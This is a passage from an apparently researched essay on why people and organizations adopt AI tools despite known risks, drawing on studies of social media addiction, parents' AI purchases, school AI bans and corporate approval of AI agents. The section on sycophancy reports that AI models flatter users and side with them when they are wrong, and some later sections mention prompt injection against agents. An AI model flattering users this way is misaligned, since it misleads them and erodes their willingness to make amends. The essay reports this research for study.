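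Calling the choice a mistake means trusting what people decide in advance over what they decide in the moment. One reason to do so is that people will pay to have their earlier decisions enforced, which they would have no reason to do if they were content with their later ones. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a 2020 experiment in which they tracked how about 2,000 American adults used Facebook, YouTube and other apps on their phones. They gave some participants an optional tool for setting daily time limits, which took effect the next day. The tool blocked an app once its limit was reached. Of this group, 89% used the tool, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, across the whole group. Participants with access were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

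In another part of the experiment, participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is evidence that social media use is habit-forming. Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The effect ranged from less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021), the first paper on the experiment, also reported evidence that people give too little attention to how habits form and are partly unaware of their self-control problems.

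The estimate that self-control problems explain 31% of use depends on the model, and the participants had answered a Facebook advertisement and been guided by the researchers in setting their limits. Even on that estimate, self-control problems do not explain the other 69% of use. People can also be right to have a product that they use more than they would like. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American users, but cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to them.

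### Mistaking flattery for good advice

Sycophancy is a different kind of problem because users may take it as a sign of quality. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the responses of 11 AI models with those of people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a dispute. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

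Three experiments with 2,405 participants measured the effects of sycophantic chatbots. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do, and the others talked to one that disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. Many participants called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest".

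Users who choose a chatbot for its good advice cannot weigh the harm of flattery against the benefit of advice if they mistake one for the other. This is a problem for the view that adopters make a reasonable trade. General skepticism about AI didn't protect participants in one of the experiments. They trusted a response less when they believed an AI system rather than a person had written it, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

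The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues left one out because participants often took neutral answers as approval. Nobody knows who was at fault in the 800 personal conflicts, and some participants may have had little to apologize for. The other two experiments used invented situations based on forum posts where the community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and the effects were larger. Participants also saw no label warning that the chatbot would flatter them, so the experiments show that people can fail to notice a hazard, but not that they discount one they know about.

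### What surveys can and cannot tell

Surveys address known hazards more directly, since they ask people what risks they see. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine having a condition such as anemia or an eating disorder and consulting a chatbot about it. On five-point scales, respondents rated the benefits at 3.65 on average and the risks at 3.54. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived benefit was associated with an increase of 0.51 standard deviations in the intention to use the chatbot, while the same increase in perceived risk was associated with a decrease of only 0.16. Beets and colleagues suggest that the association with risk is weaker because some risks don't affect the user directly, or because users haven't experienced the harm yet.

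The affect heuristic doesn't seem to explain this result. If respondents who liked chatbots had rated them as both more useful and safer, the apparent effect of risk should have shrunk once the analysis also included benefit. Instead it grew slightly, from −0.14 to −0.16, which suggests that people's views of risk and benefit were almost unrelated. Experiments on the heuristic find that its effect is weaker when people are not in a hurry, and these respondents had time to think about each scenario.

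Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analyzed British government surveys of about 9,200 adults from 2023 and 2024. Overall, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap between men and women was 16.8 percentage points among people concerned about AI's effects on mental health, and 45.7 points among those who also reported a good understanding of AI. At least 45.7% of the men in this last group therefore used AI weekly, more than double the rate for men overall. The group may have been small, but many of these men evidently used AI regularly despite seeing a hazard.

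Adopters may not have misjudged the risk. The survey asked about risks to society, including the climate and jobs, and someone who worries about the climate may still not consider harm to others when deciding whether to use AI. Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's hesitation may be a reasonable response to real harms, and that men's lower concern should not be the standard. The gender gap is also not universal. Beets and colleagues found no effect of gender on perceived risk or on the intention to use a chatbot, though they surveyed a different country in a later year and asked only about health.

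Correlations like these don't show that seeing less risk leads people to use AI. People who use AI every week may come to find it less alarming, or play down its risks to justify the habit. General trust in technology could also both raise use and lower perceived risk. Stephany and Duszynski tried to address this by matching respondents from 2023 with similar ones from 2024. Among adults under 36, greater optimism about AI's effect on society went with a rise in use from 14% to 34% for women and from 22% to 38% for men. But they were comparing different people, and they warn against reading the result as causal. The two increases are also too similar to be good evidence that optimism matters more to women.

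Even a proven causal link would not show that anyone had misjudged the risk, because neither survey compared people's beliefs with the actual danger. Making that comparison requires questions with known answers, such as whether a company trains its models on users' chats. Many users do not know the answer to that question.

### When experience is a good guide

Some of what looks like misjudgment may be reasonable learning from experience. A person who has used an AI agent daily for a year without trouble has evidence that a worried outsider lacks, and may feel good about the agent because of hundreds of uneventful tasks. Slovic himself considers feelings essential to rational behavior because they let people act quickly in a world too complicated to analyze.

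How much confidence experience justifies depends on how often the harm occurs. If a chatbot gets facts wrong every day, an attentive user will learn this within weeks. Rare attacks are another matter. Suppose the business owner thinks the monthly chance of a loss is either 1%, in which case the agent is worth keeping, or 3%, in which case it is not. The chance of a year without a loss is 0.99¹², or 89%, in the first case and 0.97¹², or 69%, in the second. An owner who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after a year without trouble, put the probability of the lower risk at

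0.89 / (0.89 + 0.69) ≈ 56%.

The owner has learned very little from the year. To be 95% confident that the risk is below the break-even figure of 2% a month, the owner would need more than 12 years without a loss. Other people's experience can supply the missing evidence, since a thousand businesses accumulate a thousand years of use in one year. But this works only if victims notice the attacks and report them, and the theft of emails may leave no sign. Experience is also a poor guide to harms that take years to appear, and when a tool flatters its users, their experience of it is itself misleading.

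Researchers could test whether adopters judge risk from experience or from a general liking for the product. People who learn from experience should be more certain about common harms than rare ones, and they should revise their estimates when they see reliable figures on attacks across many users. If adopters rely on liking, people who have never used an agent should see less danger in one after reading only about its benefits. Researchers could easily test this by repeating Finucane's experiment with agents in place of nuclear power. For harms that build up slowly, they could ask new users how much they expect to depend on an agent in five years and later check their answers, as the Michigan study did with smokers.

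## The view that competition traps adopters

A parent can estimate an AI tool's risks correctly, have perfect self-control, and still buy the tool while wishing nobody had it. If most students in a class use AI to polish their essays, a student who doesn't may get lower grades than equally able classmates. A parent who fears that AI will weaken their child's thinking may then allow it anyway. Further warnings would do little good, because the parent already believes in the danger and cannot make other families stop.

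### One parent's choice

Suppose a parent scores the four possible outcomes for their child, taking account of both grades now and skills later.

| | No other child uses AI | All other children use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Their child uses AI | 12 | 7 |
| Their child does not | 10 | 5 |

Whatever the other children do, AI adds two points for this parent's child, so the parent allows it. If all parents have the same scores, they all allow it, and every child ends up with 7 instead of the 10 they would have had if no parent had allowed it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each parent applies the break-even rule correctly for their own child, but the external harm they do to each other's children leaves everyone worse off.

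What AI is worth to this parent depends on the comparison. If the other children will use it anyway, the alternative is a score of 5, and AI is worth 7 − 5 = 2. If the alternative is a world without AI, it is worth 7 − 10 = −3. More generally, let *u*(1, *X*) be the value of using a product when a share *X* of other people use it, *u*(0, *X*) the value of going without it, and *p* the price. Then

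value of having the product = u(1, X) − u(0, X) − p,

value of the product's existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) − p.

A user is in a product market trap when they are better off having the product than going without it, but would be better off still if it did not exist. This is possible only if other people's use makes life worse for those who go without, as when the parent's score for abstaining falls from 10 to 5.

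The way out of a trap depends on how tempting it is to be the only user. With a score of 12 for being the only user, each parent who agreed to give up AI would want to break the agreement, so someone would have to enforce it. If the score were 9, each parent would prefer to keep AI away from their child as long as the others did, so an agreement that everyone trusted would hold without enforcement.

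To find a trap, researchers have to learn what people think of a world without the product. Knowing that people want it more when others have it is not enough. A messaging app becomes more useful as friends join, yet its users may all be glad that it exists. A trap can also exist without this effect, as in the table, where AI adds two points however many children use it and the parent is still trapped.

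### TikTok and Instagram

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) offered American college students money in the summer of 2023 to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. Each student responded to a series of offers that narrowed the payment they required to a $20 range. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

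The students first considered deactivating alone, while everyone else at their university stayed on the platform. They then considered deactivating when the researchers had also asked all the other participating students to do so for money. Finally, each student chose whether all participating students, including themselves, would deactivate or all would keep their accounts. Students could require payment for this collective deactivation or pay to make it happen. Students who did not use the platform answered only this last question.

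| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping one's account while others keep theirs | $55 | $47 |
| Keeping one's account after others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone keeping their accounts, according to users | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone keeping their accounts, according to non-users | −$65 | −$39 |

By the usual measure, each platform was worth about $50 to its average user. But the average user would also have paid to have everyone leave, themselves included. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for this. The median Instagram user valued everyone staying at $10, so the average was negative because a minority felt more strongly. Only 25 students in the Instagram sample did not use the platform, so the last figure in the table is rather uncertain.

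Users still wanted $37 to $39 to give up their accounts after most of their fellow students had supposedly left. In the parent's table, their score for being among the few users would be closer to 12 than to 9. Bursztyn and colleagues infer that helping students coordinate might not be enough to get them out of the trap.

The team ran the same procedure on 272 users of navigation apps, which do little to exclude people who lack them. The average value of these apps fell when students considered everyone giving them up, but it stayed positive. Part of the fall for social media may therefore come from a dislike of large technology companies or of other people staring at their phones. The fall was significantly larger for Instagram than for navigation apps.

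The students gave different reasons for staying. Among TikTok users who would prefer a world without the app, 40% said they stayed for fear of missing out and 33% mentioned addiction. For Instagram, the figures were 76% and 11%. Self-control problems can explain why someone regrets using TikTok, but they do not easily explain why the same person demands $55 to quit alone and would pay to quit along with everyone else.

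The experiment has two weaknesses. First, only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who took part. Second, the campus-wide deactivation never happened, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to join. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of it happening at 45% on average, and in the 2024 draft Bursztyn and colleagues concede that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception".

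The estimated share of trapped users also depends on the question. When the researchers asked users, with no money involved, whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. On the question with money attached, TikTok was the less popular of the two. That question was about four weeks without the platform on one campus, not its permanent disappearance, but the gap of 27 percentage points between TikTok's results on the two questions is still a reason for caution about any single estimate.

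### Parents who buy what they would ban

Three of the same economists, with two others, then looked for a trap in the use of AI for schoolwork. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026) ran two main experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18 in total. The central results come from the first, with 993 parents in the United States.

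Each parent stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their teenager to use in schoolwork. The researchers used a version of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's random-price method and carried out the result for one participant in 100. Parents gave four figures, for scenarios in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers told them that the scenario closest to the actual share would count.

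All the parents read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they use it. About half, chosen at random, also read that high-school students with access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. To see whether parents believed this, the researchers paid them for accurate guesses, both before and after the warning, about the results of real studies of AI in education.

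Parents' willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of teenagers using AI, from about $17 in the 20% scenario to about $28 in the 80% scenario, an increase of more than 60%. The warning lowered parents' estimates of AI's effect on test scores by about 16 percentage points, or 0.43 standard deviations, so that on average they expected harm instead of a benefit. It also raised the share who would prefer that no student could use AI from 44% to 57%. Yet warned parents were willing to pay only 36 cents less than the others, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.747). The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of $2.55 to a rise of $1.83, which makes a fall of much more than 10% unlikely.

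A trap explains why warned parents would still buy the subscription, but not why they would pay as much as before. Suppose a warning convinces the parent in the table that AI does one more point of harm to any child who uses it. The scores with AI drop from 12 to 11 and from 7 to 6. The parent still allows it but has a stronger reason to want a ban, since universal use is now four points worse than none. But AI now adds only one point instead of two, so the parent should pay less for it.

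In the study's formal model, the warning can leave demand unchanged if two effects cancel out. The warning makes the child's loss of skills look larger. It also implies that other children will lose skills, and in the model a person's skills are worth less when those around them are less skilled, so losing some of them matters less. It seems unlikely that many parents reasoned this way. They may instead have given a distant harm little weight, as people with present bias do. A mild worry could still have changed their answer about a ban, since answering didn't require them to give anything up.

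Other versions of the experiment suggest that warnings can reduce demand. In the second main experiment, which left out the statement about AI's benefits, the warning cut parents' willingness to pay by $4.22, or about 19%. The working paper, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), shows that the warning also weakened the effect of peers, from $2.09 to $1.41 for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of teenagers using AI. A stronger warning in a later experiment, based on a broad review of research, also lowered demand. But in every version, parents still offered more when more teenagers used AI. This held when each parent saw only one scenario and so could not adjust their answers to look consistent. In one such test with 186 parents, the average offer was $17.98 when 20% of teenagers used AI and $26.02 when 80% did.

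### Pressure to keep up or learning from others

Parents might pay more when AI is popular because they take its popularity as a sign of quality, as diners do when they choose a crowded restaurant. They would then be learning from other families rather than being trapped by competition with them, and hearing that many teenagers use AI should raise their opinion of it and make them less supportive of a ban.

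Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in two further experiments. They asked 200 parents to imagine that either 20% or 80% of teenagers used AI, and support for a ban was about the same in both groups. They then told 674 American parents that about 40% or about 80% of teenagers in their state used it. Each figure was true of some group of earlier respondents. Parents who saw the higher figure rated the AI product 0.18 points better on a ten-point scale and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to support a ban, but neither difference was statistically significant. They also did not think skill with AI would matter more to their child's future, which is evidence against the idea that parents buy AI because its spread makes AI skills more valuable.

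The researchers' conclusion that they have ruled out learning about quality as the driver is a little too strong. The two figures differed by 40 percentage points, but they changed parents' beliefs about peer use by only 15 points. Based on the main experiment's results, a shift of that size would raise willingness to pay by less than $3. If a better opinion of AI caused such a small increase, the improvement in opinion would be hard to detect.

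Parents' comments support this view more directly. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 458 parents why their teenager used AI even though they favored a ban. About 20% cited social pressure, such as not wanting their child to fall behind, and this was the most common type of answer. Many of the others described no trap, saying that they allowed AI only for hobbies or under supervision, or that they could not control what their teenager did. The parents who cited social pressure were about 9% of all the parents in the experiment. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because people do not always write down their full reasons. But they also counted answers that a parent who is happy to adopt AI could give, such as that a teenager should know how to use it because it is so common.

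In the experiment with 200 parents, most said their child would be at a disadvantage without AI, and most would not let their child use it if no classmates did. These parents resemble the one who gives being the only user a score of 9, and would stop if they trusted others to stop. But their answers were hypothetical, and the parents in the main experiment were willing to pay about $17 even when only 20% of teenagers used AI.

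The peer effect was similar for Khanmigo, an AI tutor, and Photomath, an app that solves math problems. But 56% of parents supported a ban on AI math solvers, compared with 39% for the tutor. Parents seem to feel pressure to keep up with their peers even when they would rather not ban the AI.

### Doubts about the parents' trap

The samples came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. The researchers excluded the parents who answered a question about the payment procedure incorrectly, leaving only 49.9%, which makes the answers more reliable but the sample less typical. According to their parents, 94.5% of the teenagers in the main experiment already used AI, mostly through free plans. Willingness to pay for the subscription therefore measures demand for a better version of what most families already had, and a parent who offered nothing might still have a child who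 used AI.

The question about a ban is weak for a different reason. Parents could say yes without giving up anything or considering how schools would enforce the rule, and the question covered every AI tool for every student, including tutors that many of them liked. In the social media study, researchers asked users to value joint deactivation with real money at stake, but nobody has yet run a similar study with parents and AI. Researchers could ask parents how much they would pay, or would have to be paid, for their child's whole school to give up AI for a term.

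Parents may also be wrong about how many other teenagers use AI. In the main experiment they gave all four scenarios a substantial chance of being true, although the actual share was above 70% in every region sampled except South Dakota, which suggests that some underestimated it. But that share includes teenagers who rarely used AI, and only 39% used it frequently. A parent who hears that 80% of teenagers use AI and imagines them all relying on it every day overestimates the competition by about a factor of two. Believing the share is 80% instead of 39% would add about $7.50 to what the parent would pay, at $1.83 for every 10 percentage points.

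If parents overestimate how heavily other children use AI, some of the pressure they feel comes from that mistake, even if they understand the risks of AI. Accurate figures could then relieve the pressure without a ban. The 15-point shift in the experiment with 674 parents suggests that figures from researchers can change parents' beliefs, though by less than the figures would imply.

### When poor coordination means too little adoption

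People whose choices depend on each other can also end up adopting too little. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors whose hospital introduces AI, such as software that writes up their consultations. A doctor can reject the software, use it just to save time on notes, or adopt it fully by reorganizing appointments around it. Full adoption is worth the disruption only when enough colleagues do the same, because otherwise booking systems and staff keep to the old schedule.

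Suppose partial use brings a doctor a benefit of 4 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 3. Full adoption brings a direct benefit of 2 at a cost of 5, plus a share of the hospital's savings worth 8 if enough doctors take part. A doctor who goes first gets 2 − 5 = −3, so everyone settles for partial use and a gain of 3. If they all moved together, each would get 2 − 5 + 8 = 5. In Ercole's notation, full adoption can sustain itself if

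αB > (c₀ − c_P) + (b_P − b_G).

The left side is the doctor's share of the savings. The right side, here 4 + 2 = 6, is the extra cost of full adoption plus the direct benefit the doctor gives up by choosing it over partial use. Ercole did not fit the model to data, so the model shows only that such a trap is possible.

The doctors and the parents differ in how each new adopter affects others. Another student with AI makes things worse for classmates without it, while another doctor who adopts fully makes full adoption more worthwhile for colleagues. Evidence that people respond to their peers therefore does not by itself show that too many have adopted. Companies may also feel pressure to keep up with competitors, but whether this leads them to adopt too much AI depends on how each company's adoption affects the others.

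### School bans as a way out

When each family would give up AI only if others did too, a rule for everyone can succeed where advice to individuals fails. The two largest school districts in the United States introduced such rules in September 2026. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students up to eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's enrollment. According to *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026), high schools can use AI only in certain pilot programs, AI literacy courses and career classes, with exceptions for students with disabilities.

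In the same week, Los Angeles announced a one-year AI moratorium for all of its roughly 378,000 students, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. The district now uses software to block generative AI on the laptops and tablets it gives students. The moratorium surprised even the school board, according to Dale (2026) in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

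Parents had campaigned for restrictions in both cities. In March, New York had proposed leaving most decisions about students' use of AI to individual teachers, but it dropped the plan after a backlash. One would expect this opposition from parents who want a common rule, but it is weak evidence of a trap. Schools had chosen the classroom software, so these parents were partly objecting to other people's decisions. Some may also have been worried about privacy or other people's children.

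A district has bargaining power that a single family lacks. Education Week (2026) reported that New York plans to switch off the generative AI in roughly 38 educational tools on school devices, and to drop any tool whose maker cannot separate the AI from the rest of the product. Kelly Clancy, who leads a group of parents wary of AI in schools, told Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, that restrictions can push companies to remove the most problematic features. Opponents of New York's ban think it will deprive students of skills they need after graduation. If they are right, the city may adopt too little AI.

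The bans are weakest on homework, where competition between students is probably strongest. Many educators told Axios, for *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025), that schools cannot stop students from using ChatGPT on their own devices. A family that ignores the ban while others obey it gets the 12 in the table. The ban could work mainly by assuring parents that others are stopping too, if most parents are like those who said they would stop if classmates did. But if most are like the TikTok users who wanted to keep their accounts after others had left, the ban needs enforcement that schools cannot provide at home. Both districts also blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but within months New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it and Los Angeles was considering looser rules.

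If parents pay for AI mainly so that their children can keep up, home spending on it should fall in these districts relative to similar ones without a ban. No such comparison seems to be public yet, and the early evidence is anecdotal. A month into the school year, New York students told Gould that they had caught staff using AI for slideshows, quizzes and posters (*AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*, 2026). The rules appear to allow this, but some students argued that their teachers should not be able to use AI if they couldn't use it themselves.

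## How organizations approve tools they have doubts about

A company can approve an AI tool that wouldn't be worth using for anyone who had to bear all of its harms, because the benefits and harms can fall on different people. One employee may save time with an AI agent, and a manager may get the credit. If the agent leaks customer data, a security officer may have to explain the breach, and the affected customers don't work at the company. When a parent buys an AI subscription, by contrast, the same household gets the benefit and much of the harm.

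### Divided gains and losses

The small business in the earlier example saved $400 a month with an agent that could lose it $20,000, so by the break-even rule it could accept a monthly chance of loss of up to 2%. Suppose instead that three quarters of the $20,000 falls on customers, who have to deal with stolen data and fraudulent charges. The firm now risks only $5,000 of its own money, and its break-even probability rises to 400/5,000, or 8%. If *s* is the share of the loss *L* that the firm bears, and *B* is the monthly benefit, the firm gains by adopting whenever

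p < B / (s × L).

If the monthly chance of a loss is 5%, the firm saves $400 against an expected loss of $250, so it expects a net gain of $150. But the firm and its customers together have an expected loss of $1,000 for the same $400 saving.

People inside the firm also gain and lose different amounts. Suppose a sales manager would receive $50 a month of the saving as a bonus and lose $500 after an attack. The head of security would get none of the saving but expects a breach to do $2,000 of damage to their career.

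| | Monthly benefit | Loss if an attack succeeds | Highest acceptable monthly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm and customers together | $400 | $20,000 | 2% |
| Firm | $400 | $5,000 | 8% |
| Sales manager | $50 | $500 | 10% |
| Head of security | $0 | $2,000 | 0% |

If the true chance is 5%, the agent does more harm than good, but the manager and the firm will both want it anyway. If it is 1%, the agent is worth having, but the head of security would still turn it down. Executives in large corporations often behave like the head of security, according to a management article in BusinessDay, because lower-level managers in effect bet their careers on each decision. A security team that gains nothing from a tool has reason to object even to good ones, so overruling the team is not always a mistake.

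### Managers and probabilities

The break-even rule also assumes that someone in the firm considers the probability. James March and Zur Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, concluded that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates and strongly influenced by performance targets. Managers also distinguish sharply between gambling, where the odds are fixed, and taking business risks, which they tend to think they can control after taking them on.

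A manager deciding whether to approve an AI agent would want to know how bad a breach could be and what the company could do about it. The manager would focus less on whether the monthly chance of a breach is 1% or 3%, though that difference decides whether the agent is worth having for the firm and its customers. In *Risk Taking*, Shapira drew on a survey of 700 managers, who built scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. This is sensible when nobody knows the probability, because imagining a false invoice may prompt a manager to cap the agent's payments.

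But a manager can overestimate how much control the company has. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 of them around the world. It found that 56% did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought it could do so within an hour. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% said their organization had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Some respondents may not have known because shutting down systems is somebody else's job, and ISACA sells courses and credentials in AI risk. Still, a company that has never tried to stop its AI systems has little basis for thinking it can control them.

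Laughhunn, Payne and Crum found in 1980 that managers whose firms were missing their target returns took more risks than managers whose firms were exceeding them, unless the possible loss was ruinous. Similarly, a department that has promised to cut costs with AI and is behind schedule may accept an agent it would otherwise have rejected, particularly if most of the damage from an attack would fall on customers.

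This research is decades old and did not concern software that acts on its own. Researchers could repeat it by showing managers the same agent with different attack rates and seeing whether their approvals change.

### How exceptions become normal

An organization's doubts can also fade after it adopts a tool. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. On earlier flights, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded, which their designers had not expected. Engineers tried repairs and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which each departure from expected performance that caused no accident became part of the standard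 for judging the next one.

Vaughan's *System Effects* found the same pattern in the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, after years in which pieces of insulating foam had struck shuttles during launch. In both cases the warnings were hard to interpret at the time. A flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected a repeat, while others happened so often that they seemed to show the shuttle working as predicted. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule left no time to thoroughly study problems the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

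NASA had a formal review before each launch to catch errors. But the reviewers depended on the project teams for information and ended up endorsing the teams' earlier judgments. NASA's internal safety staff got their funding and authority from the agency they were checking, and could not run independent tests.

A company could drift in the same way with an agent. Suppose the agent starts with permission to read invoices, which carries a 0.5% monthly chance of a loss. The company then lets it draft payments, make small payments, email suppliers and change their bank details. Each new permission adds half a percentage point, which the reviewers consider a small change from what they have already approved. The chance is now 2.5%, above the 2% that makes sense for the firm and its customers. To catch the drift, the reviewers would have to compare each request with the original standard rather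 than with what they last approved.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to prompt injection in December 2025. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a comment on Rehberger's essay, Willison wondered whether anyone would care about the problem without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. The lack of such a case is weaker evidence of safety for agents than the lack of a disaster was for O-rings, because agents face attackers who look for weaknesses, and those attackers have more reason to target agents as more companies give agents access to money.

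Vaughan found that NASA's managers broke no rules and had come to believe the shuttle was safe to fly, according to a summary by Psych Safety. Popular accounts instead describe normalization as a habit of ignoring safety rules. A company that approves an agent while still worried about it is not yet convinced that the agent is safe, so normalization can explain only how the worry later disappears.

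In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security firm Illumio, described a similar drift. He said organizations find it hard to define in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."

### What decision makers report

Most surveys of how companies approve AI come from firms that sell protection against it. For one of the most direct, the research firm Sapio surveyed 3,700 business and IT decision makers in 23 countries for TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security arm. *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (Trend Micro, 2026) reports that 67% of respondents had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called the concerns "extreme" but said the concerns had been overridden to keep pace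 with competitors and internal demand.

These answers suggest that many organizations adopt AI over someone's known objections. They do not show that the objections were right, and someone who felt pressured may still have refused. The phrase "competitors and internal demand" combines two explanations. A firm that adopts a tool because its rivals have may be unable to hold back unless they do too. If the demand comes from a sales department that would not pay for a breach, the problem is how the firm divides gains and losses internally, and an agreement among competitors would not solve it.

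Of the 1,100 IT and security decision makers in the survey that Zorz reports, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. This gap suggests that confidence depends partly on how vague the question is. When respondents named their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, the least popular answer. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can reach one another, so it benefits if companies worry about this.

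*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the survey, 87% wanted faster authorization of AI projects to stay competitive. Of these, 91% also wanted a more effective way to approve, monitor and control AI, so about 79% of the whole sample wanted both. Pogorelec sees a contradiction in wanting to shorten a process they don't trust, but an approval process can be both slow and poor. Strong governance, access controls and responsible use were among the highest priorities for 45% of respondents, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible.

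More than half of the respondents in that survey said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the figure was 56% for robotic process automation, which is software that companies buy so that nobody has to supervise repetitive office work. In ISACA's poll, 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, 26% said humans review selected decisions afterward, and 20% did not know what their organization did.

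The *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* (2026), an official British survey, gives some support to the vendors' account. Only 24% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had security measures in place for its risks. Some of the rest had not started using AI and did not need such measures yet. The survey also covers businesses where nobody had thought about the risk, which is different from approving a tool despite doubts. No official survey seems to ask decision makers whether they have approved AI against their own judgment.

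### Shadow AI

Employees can also adopt AI tools without asking anyone, which is known as shadow AI. They get the full benefit of finishing their work sooner, while most of the damage from a leak falls on the employer and its customers. An employee who bears 1% of a $20,000 loss would lose $200 in a leak. If the tool saves them time worth $40 a month, then by the formula above they gain from using it as long as the monthly chance of a leak is below 20%.

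The National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe, which sells software for changing employees' security habits, polled 6,500 people in seven countries. According to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*, nearly two-thirds used AI tools. Of these users, 43% said they shared sensitive work information with the tools without their employer's knowledge, and 58% had received no training on the security or privacy risks. Many may therefore not have known the risks.

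Others do know the risks. A mid-level manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne's researchers that AI was less secure than the company's main systems and that blocking access did not work. The manager uploaded company data anyway and added, "I understand the security implications." This is a clear case of accepting a bundled risk, though the risk was mostly to other people.

Records of what employees do are better evidence than their answers to surveys. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) used data from the company's monitoring software at 222 companies. Personal accounts made up 32.3% of employees' ChatGPT use and 58.2% of their use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Of all interactions with AI tools, 39.7% involved sensitive data, and the average employee entered such data about once every three days. Cyberhaven sells tools to prevent data leaks, and its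 customers, who set their own definitions of "sensitive", may differ from other companies. The 39.7% does not measure shadow AI, because it includes sensitive data that employees entered into company accounts, possibly with permission.

Banning an AI tool may not make a company safer, because employees may switch to unapproved tools, a practice called shadow AI. Suppose an approved agent would carry a 1.5% monthly chance of a loss if all employees used it, and that the chance is proportional to the number of users. If the company bans the agent and a third of employees switch to personal tools that are three times as risky, the chance is still 1.5%, and the company has lost the agent's benefits. If only a tenth switch, the chance falls to 0.45%. A company therefore needs to know how many employees would ignore a ban to tell whether it would reduce the risk.

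### Organizations that hold back

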